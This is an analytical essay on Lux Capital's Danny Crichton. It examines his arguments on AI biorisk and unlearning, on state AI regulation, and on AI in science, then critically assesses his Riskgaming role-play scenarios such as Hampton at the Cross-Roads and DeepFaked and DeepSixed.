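Crichton answered the Ebola question himself in March 2024, writing in Lux Capital's *Democratizing WMD* that the fears were real. He said a chatbot could help a reasonably skilled person make a biological or chemical weapon, and that the necessary equipment was becoming less of an obstacle. Earlier, in *Reckless Regulators*, he had called AI's supposedly new national security capabilities "wildly oversold", arguing that nature already supplies deadly pathogens.

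He still didn't want developers to strip the knowledge out of their models, and he explained why by examining one attempt to do so. A group of researchers had written 4,157 multiple-choice questions on topics close to weapons-making, to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any. They had also devised a training method called CUT, which pushes a model towards a novice's grasp of the hazardous topics while limiting damage to the rest of its knowledge. The researchers reported that the treated models did worse on these questions but held up well on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

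Crichton looked at the MMLU biology questions and found them to be at the level of a college course. A good score shows that the treated model can still help a student, but not that it can help a working virologist, who needs much of the knowledge that CUT removes. He argued that nuclear weapons involve techniques with no other use, while bioweapons research is hard to tell apart from ordinary biology. This is his most careful argument about AI, because he starts from what the researchers measured and identifies what they left out.

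He then overstated his case by writing that the world could speed up biology with AI or block its use for safety's sake, but that doing both would be nearly impossible. But a developer could give the full model to virologists whose laboratories it has checked and a restricted one to everyone else. That wouldn't work for open models, which users can change as they like, so his dilemma is hardest to avoid with the kind of AI he most wants to spread.

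Crichton would rather assume that everyone already has the information and put effort into detecting outbreaks, preventive medicine and public health, which would also help against natural pandemics. But besides providing information, a chatbot can work out why an experiment failed, which may keep an amateur from giving up. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) published findings from an expert discussion whose participants broadly agreed that AI is reshaping biological risk. Several of them stressed that language models give more people access to both knowledge and problem-solving. That is hard to reconcile with Crichton's claim that "nothing has really changed", though he was writing about much weaker models. The size of the danger remains in dispute, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the evidence behind the most catastrophic warnings as limited.

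Screening DNA orders is another control, and it doesn't restrict AI models. In *The nightmare specter of designer bioweapons*, a 2024 Lux Capital episode, Crichton interviewed Kevin Flyangolts of Aclid, which uses AI to predict what a DNA sequence might do so that manufacturers can check on the customers who order it. A seller can refuse an order even when the buyer has learned everything from a chatbot. Screening suits Crichton's approach better than CUT does, but he hadn't mentioned it in his essay, and it doesn't stop someone who can print DNA at home.

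### State laws and data centres

In July 2025, Crichton wrote in City Journal about a proposal to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate had just struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. He supported the proposal because he feared that differing state rules would burden developers, hurt open-source projects that couldn't afford lawyers, and help China. He added that the proposal was never meant to stop all AI regulation.

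Crichton cited as a precedent the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed by huge majorities as local rules restricting the early internet were multiplying. That act, in his words, gave the internet "a clear set of rules", whereas the 2025 proposal would have blocked the states' rules without replacing them with national ones. Crichton had attacked Biden's order two years earlier, and he did not name any federal rule he would accept for the most powerful models.

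He also called SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, an "unmitigated disaster", but did not describe it. It was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. If startups could build good models for a few hundred thousand dollars, as he had predicted, the bill would not have applied to them. It posed more of a risk to startups that build on large open models, because it might have made companies such as Meta less willing to release those models.

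Crichton attributed the lopsided vote to a popular backlash, which he named "Fear Of Change Under Pressure". He sympathised with illustrators, doctors and programmers but insisted their professions would survive, and he wanted the government to help people retrain. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* offers another explanation, a growing discomfort with centralising authority over AI regulation. A senator can want to protect state powers without fearing AI, so the vote is poor evidence of how frightened the public was.

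His latest known comments on AI law date from March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt data-centre growth until Congress regulated AI. In objections quoted by City Journal (2026), he wrote that AI companies already share their wealth through taxes and fees, and that a demand to prevent "job displacement" could keep construction frozen even while total employment grew, since workers would still be changing jobs. The second objection identifies a real flaw in the drafting. Neither addresses the purpose stated in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), "to ensure the safety of humanity".

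### Instruments, proofs and thinking

Crichton's oldest argument about science at Lux is that new instruments have often brought about its largest transitions. He made it in "An Eikon of instrumental progress", a January 2022 essay on a Lux-backed maker of imaging technology, and returned to it with Wolfe in 2023, using the microscope as his example. The qualifier "often" is needed because Darwin thought of natural selection without a new instrument.

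AI might be the next such instrument, or something more. Lux Capital's *On the frontiers of research at the Lux AI Summit*, from late 2025, calls AI tools "miraculous correlation machines". The phrase appears in an unsigned introduction and echoes a guest, the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, who says "amazing correlation machine" in the interview. Cho meant that large models trained on enough data already capture the statistical patterns in it. He thinks researchers should now work on causation, because without it they make discoveries mostly by accident.

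The description already understated what AI models could do. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That was enough for a gold medal. The models may well have learned from correlations, but no one could tell from that label, or from "crunching numbers", what they would be able to do.

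Cho also distinguished between solving known problems and discovering something new, and that distinction holds up better. The people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers. Mathematics also needs no laboratory. The summit's other guest, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho, said that scientists don't make discoveries from the literature alone and also have to run new experiments. AI can help scientists do more with scarce data. Ho's team trained a model on many kinds of fluid, from blood to oceans, then adapted it with one simulation of a certain kind of exploding star. Only five such simulations exist, and the adapted model could make predictions about another. But somebody still had to produce those simulations, just as somebody in biology still has to build the microscope, so AI's success at mathematics doesn't refute Crichton's argument about instruments.

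Crichton said little in the interview, but he observed that AI research had swung from symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules of true and false, to statistical ones. He suggested there might be "some beautiful fusion in the middle". Mathematicians already have programs that check proofs by strict logic, and pairing one with a statistical model that finds proofs comes close to what he described.

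He is less sure about what AI does to human thinking. In Lux Capital's *Can AI teach us critical thinking?*, from July 2025, he narrates excerpts from six people, including the economist Paul Collier and the political scientist Brian Klaas, on decisions, risk-taking and dopamine. The episode notes call it "an open question" whether people who leave their reading and hard thinking to AI can still learn to think critically. In City Journal that month he was more pessimistic, writing that AI-written assignments "make a mockery of education", although he expected teachers to keep their jobs. Students may still learn less, which would weaken his answer to the backlash, because workers must be able to learn in order to retrain.

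## Riskgaming: role-play scenarios on AI and other crises

Crichton thinks people remember little of a long article or policy memo. In an October 2024 interview with the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy, published by O'Shaughnessy's firm OSV, he said he could teach someone more in two hours of play than they would get from "an eight-hour book". He built the Riskgaming programme on that belief. In each game, or scenario, each player gets a character with a job and private goals, and the players then bargain with one another.

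The idea dates from the end of the pandemic. When Crichton arrived at Lux, health rules still limited its Menlo Park office to one person per room, and the staff met founders on Zoom or through glass. Networking events later came back, but people told him the events felt like the same old thing. He knew wargames from his background in foreign policy and had played hundreds of board games at home, where he and his husband keep about 650. In early 2023 he started writing the first scenario, and more than 200 founders tried it.

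### How a game runs

Lux Capital has two formats for its role-play scenarios, which Crichton and his colleague Laurence Pevsner described in a 2025 podcast episode, *Riskgaming State of the Union*. One is a simulation for six to nine people that takes several hours. The other is closer to a party game, for dozens of conference guests who have about an hour.

In the long format, players get a badge, a briefing on the crisis and a private sheet that sets out their character's allies, enemies, goals and money. In each scene that follows, players read a short guide, negotiate openly or in private, and fill in a decision sheet. Random event cards add surprises. The organisers enter the decisions in a spreadsheet, which calculates measures such as the share price and, eventually, everyone's score.

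Crichton bans phones and keeps everything on paper. When O'Shaughnessy asked whether an AI had ever taken a role, Crichton said no, but he was curious about virtual versions in which AI agents could negotiate.

He also said his designs differ from the usual Washington wargame because "there are no judges". He writes incentives that are as realistic as he can make them and lets people choose. The designer still has to decide how much a campaign donation moves the polls, but does so beforehand in a spreadsheet, whereas an umpire would decide during the game. The formula treats every group alike, but players can't argue with it as they could with an umpire.

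### Hampton at the Cross-Roads

Crichton starts each design with a question. For the first, he asked why the shipyard that matters most to American naval power is on the sinking coast around Norfolk, Virginia, which he considers the worst possible place for it. Lux Capital's *Hampton at the Cross-Roads* provides everything a host needs to run the game, including name badges.

In the story, a fictional Hurricane Helen has devastated the region in 2024 and severely damaged an aircraft carrier. The players have to settle whether America should order more carriers from the yard or scale back. There are six of them, and their goals collide:

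| Character | What the player wants | What the player can use |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor | Re-election, the congressional representative's defeat, a strong union | $500,000 more each scene |
| Representative | Re-election, the mayor's defeat, a small union | $2.5 million more each scene |
| Shipyard chief executive | A higher share price, through as many carrier orders as possible | $100 million, once |
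| Admiral | A carrier deal that passes the Senate, then promotion | Three press officers |
| Union president | More members and political friends | $2 million, plus $200 per member each scene |
| Newsletter writer | More subscribers | Three articles each scene |

None of these goals is to protect the yard from the next storm. The mayor's comes closest, because losing the yard would mean losing a way of life, but the mayor also has to win an election.

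Crichton explained to O'Shaughnessy that the region would be safer if everyone gave up a little, but for each of them the losses would come straight away. A sturdier yard would cost the company some of its earnings, and a chief executive who misses quarterly targets may lose the job. The mayor and the representative would have to ask for taxes now, from voters who may not work at the yard and who wonder why Washington isn't paying. The admiral needs friends in Congress to get promoted.

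The chief executive has far more money than any other player, but spending it pushes the share price down. The admiral can ask Congress for up to three carriers, and each extra one lowers the odds of approval. Because a rejected request is worse for the admiral than an approved request for no ships, a cautious player may ask for none and leave the fleet no bigger. The admiral must also deliver a majority of union jobs, since the president wants them in a swing state. But the chief executive wants to keep the union weak and has hinted that the admiral might one day join the company's board.

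One example is Margaux MacColl's account of an evening as union president, which Lux Capital quoted from The Information at the launch. MacColl begged the representative, played by a software engineer named Mike Koscinski, to take $2 million, the union's entire starting fund, and support more union jobs. MacColl thought they had a deal until Koscinski went into a closed meeting with the chief executive and came out insisting he had stood up to "powerful entrenched interests". His role rewarded him for keeping the union small, so MacColl had good reason to worry. The bargaining MacColl describes was about jobs and didn't touch on the flooding.

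O'Shaughnessy had read that players tended to choose whatever helped their character soonest. Crichton didn't dispute this, and gave a real-life parallel from a forum of about 18 energy-company chiefs he had taken part in ten years earlier. One of them said that the first company to invest in a smart grid would see its return on equity slip, perhaps by only 0.1 per cent, and fall to the bottom of its peer group. The board would then fire the chief executive. The companies could all have invested if they had agreed to accept lower returns together, but O'Shaughnessy pointed out that the law forbids such collusion. An executive who hasn't upgraded the grid also has an obvious motive for blaming the shareholders.

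Hampton shows that sensible people with these rewards can leave a shipyard exposed to floods, but it can't show that this is why the real one is still there. Moving the docks and thousands of skilled workers might cost more than putting up with the floods, and the players would still behave as they do, because Crichton wrote their rewards. He did interview the Navy's head of procurement and draw on Michael Klare's book about the Pentagon and climate change and Michael Fabey's about shipyard workers. The rewards also don't determine every move. By April 2024 he had watched about 16 teams play, and he wrote that each had found strategies nobody had tried before.

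### Deepfakes and a divided room

DeepFaked and DeepSixed is a cooperative game set in a White House centre where officials and companies pool what they know about threats to a presidential election. It came out of a conversation in late 2023 with Miles Taylor and Evan Burfield of TheFuture.us, a policy studio. NBC News covered the first run, in January 2024, which had 54 players.

According to Lux Capital's *DeepFaked and DeepSixed*, ten of the 54 roles are in the White House and six in the State Department. Others include the heads of the CIA and FBI, television executives, and managers at firms with names like MacroHard and WhutsUpp. Each player starts with a backstory and some clues. The game has two scenes, one before election day and one during and after the vote, each followed by a debriefing. Players walk around comparing clues, and when some seem to fit together, they report a threat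 to the "center director". The group gains points for real threats and loses them for false alarms.

Shortly before the 2024 election, Lux ran the game in New York and Washington in the same week, with about 100 players in all. Senator Mark Warner joined the Washington group and found help with his character's threat. Crichton reported in Lux Capital's *Introducing our new scenario, DeepFaked and DeepSixed* that the New York group scored 10.5 and the Washington group 5.5.

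He and Pevsner had two explanations for the gap. The New York players, mostly from technology and finance, included more of what Pevsner called "super-connectors", people who introduced other players to each other when their clues seemed related. In Washington, some players thought their own clue was unimportant and kept it to themselves to reduce the noise, so the group lacked facts it needed. Both groups did better in their second scene, which Crichton took as a sign that people should build working relationships before a crisis.

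This is the closest Riskgaming has come to an experiment, but it is a weak one. Each city played only once, and the two groups differed in much more than profession. A hundred players can't fill two sets of 54 roles, so some clues may have been missing or harder to find. The improvement in the second scene could just as easily have come from players learning the rules as from their learning to trust each other. The scoring also favours New York's style, because an irrelevant clue takes up only a little of the room's time, whereas staff in a real intelligence centre receive reports all day and have to discard most of them.

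Crichton went further and listed what he called "some of our findings". He wrote that elections happen too rarely for officials to maintain a permanent defence, so America needs a reserve force of security specialists and should send most of them to the few counties that decide the result. These proposals are reasonable, but they don't depend on the scores, and he could have made them without anybody playing the game.

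The game's premise was also gloomier than the election itself. In December, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the feared wave of deceptive, targeted deepfakes "didn't really materialize". A fake recording of President Biden, one notorious case that year, came from a Democratic consultant who said he wanted to raise alarms about AI. One quiet year doesn't make the preparation foolish. Crichton's game also covers hackers and foreign influence campaigns, and federal agencies did blame Russia for several fake videos that October. But players who remember the game vividly may overestimate the likelihood of an attack.

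The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) describes a more open design. The centre held five tabletop exercises in five states that spring and summer, covering eight kinds of threat, some of which participants had proposed. Such an exercise can reveal dangers the organisers hadn't thought of, whereas players in DeepFaked score only for threats that Crichton has hidden in the clues. The centre concluded that AI mostly makes existing problems worse.

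### Generals as founders

In No Man's Land, a scenario about AI and national security, players swap jobs. Generals and admirals ran young startups seeking exponential growth, while technology executives negotiated the Pentagon's annual budget. Lux staged it with Bloomberg at the company's headquarters. In the scenario, a fictional President Chuck Branner demanded more automation of the government and national security. Crichton wrote that "hilarity ensued" as each side pointed out the other's obvious mistakes.

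The role swap is clever because it puts experts in the room. When a general botches a funding round, a founder can explain what went wrong, and if Crichton has misjudged how founders get paid, someone will probably tell him. Hampton players are less able to correct the game because few of them have run a shipyard. Crichton's account describes how the players got on, but it has no scores or budget totals, so it isn't evidence of how AI would change the Pentagon.

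Lux invests in defence startups, so it has a stake in what the generals learn. Crichton later said the game centred on defence procurement, and an officer who has spent an evening playing a founder running out of cash may be more sympathetic to such companies. But the role swap also makes executives find out why the Pentagon can't buy everything they build.

### Cars, water and smart drugs

By the time of the 2025 episode, Lux had designed seven games and published four. Powering Up is about China's dominance in electric cars. Southwest Silicon, designed by Ian Curtiss, is about chip factories near Phoenix that compete with farms and new houses for scarce water. Some farms have held their water rights for 150 years, and a developer in Phoenix has to prove a hundred-year supply before building homes. To get water to a factory, a company must piece together rights from many owners along the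 route, preferably without the owners knowing. One player represents a Native American tribe with large water rights. Players in London asked for a British equivalent of the tribe, and the hosts tried using the Welsh.

That London game was quiet until the end, when the player choosing a site for the factory got the cities bidding loudly against each other. Pevsner thought real deals often go this way, with months of dull paperwork before a public fight. That may be true, but the game's deadline could also explain the noise, since negotiations with a fixed closing time tend to get louder near the end.

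Pevsner designed Gray Matter, a game in the party format that uses mind-enhancing drugs as a metaphor for AI. Players barter clue cards and decide whether to publish what they know to other players, fact-checkers and the drug regulator. Characters who depend on attention, such as podcasters, gain by publishing, while investors may gain by keeping quiet. Any player who keeps both of their clues secret earns a large bonus. At a retreat in Carmel for the heads of Lux's companies, players published about 96 times. A Lux employee tied for first place after jumping in front of the public board to stop a rival from posting a clue, then buying his silence.

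Most players in Carmel finished with about five cards, but one had 16, and nobody knew how. In New York, two players finished with none because they thought the aim was to give them away. Pevsner called this human nature and compared it to philanthropy, but the two players seem to have misunderstood the rules. That matters for every claim about how players respond to incentives, because an observer who sees a generous trade can't tell whether the player is kind, is planning something or has misread the card.

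### Technologists and Washington players

Crichton told O'Shaughnessy that, across his games, technologists start out very cooperative and grow more competitive as they pursue their own goals. Politicians and policymakers in Washington start out fighting, find that nobody can win that way, and begin to cooperate. When he mixes the two, they are like "oil and water". The technologists feel betrayed in the first rounds, and by the time the Washington players are ready to make a deal, nobody trusts them, and often the group never comes together.

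The story is plausible, but he didn't say how many games it rests on or how he measured cooperation, and the observer had also designed the games. There is no known controlled comparison. A simple one would use a single scenario, assign people to technology, Washington and mixed tables, and have someone who doesn't know which table is which count the deals made and broken in each scene.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Players are invited or sign up, and a startup founder at a venture capital firm's office has a reason to be agreeable at first, since the host might invest. The technologists' shift toward competition may also have little to do with technology. When experimental economists ask ordinary volunteers to keep paying into a common pot, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. The Washington pattern is more surprising and more worth checking.

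The deepfake runs are inconclusive. Washington's players guarded their clues at first, as he would expect, but the game was cooperative, so New York's players had no reason to turn on each other.

Crichton's main purpose for the games doesn't depend on the pattern being true. He says Riskgaming is mainly about empathy, by which he means understanding why people with different incentives can or can't work together. He also sees it as practice in making decisions when the facts are unclear. When O'Shaughnessy asked whether the games had affected Lux's investments, Crichton said he didn't know that they had, but thought they had improved people's decision-making. He added that senators are eager to play, though their aides see the games as five hours lost from a crowded schedule.

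Eagerness alone doesn't show that the games improve people's decisions. To show that, Lux would have to compare the later decisions of players with those of similar people who didn't play. Lux Capital's *The power of games* instead cites Prussia, whose army practised wargames and then decisively won the Franco-Prussian War. But Prussia and its allies also mobilised faster and had better artillery, so the victory is weak evidence that the games helped.

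Games do have one advantage over analysis. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Crichton names as an influence, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Another player can suggest one, as the Hampton teams seem to have done. But an unexpected move shows only that something is possible, and estimating how likely it is takes other evidence. Adding numbers to the game doesn't provide that evidence. The newsletter that introduced the deepfake game also quoted a Wall Street Journal article on military simulations, which warned that quantifying something like morale "requires arbitrary decisions". Setting the price of a vote in Hampton Roads requires them too.

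Crichton claims that games do more than build empathy when he calls a game "in some ways a replacement of the policy memo". Readers can look up a memo's sources and argue with its reasoning. Someone who has spent three hours playing the mayor has felt the pressure of an election and will probably remember it longer than a memo, but Crichton chose how strong to make that pressure.
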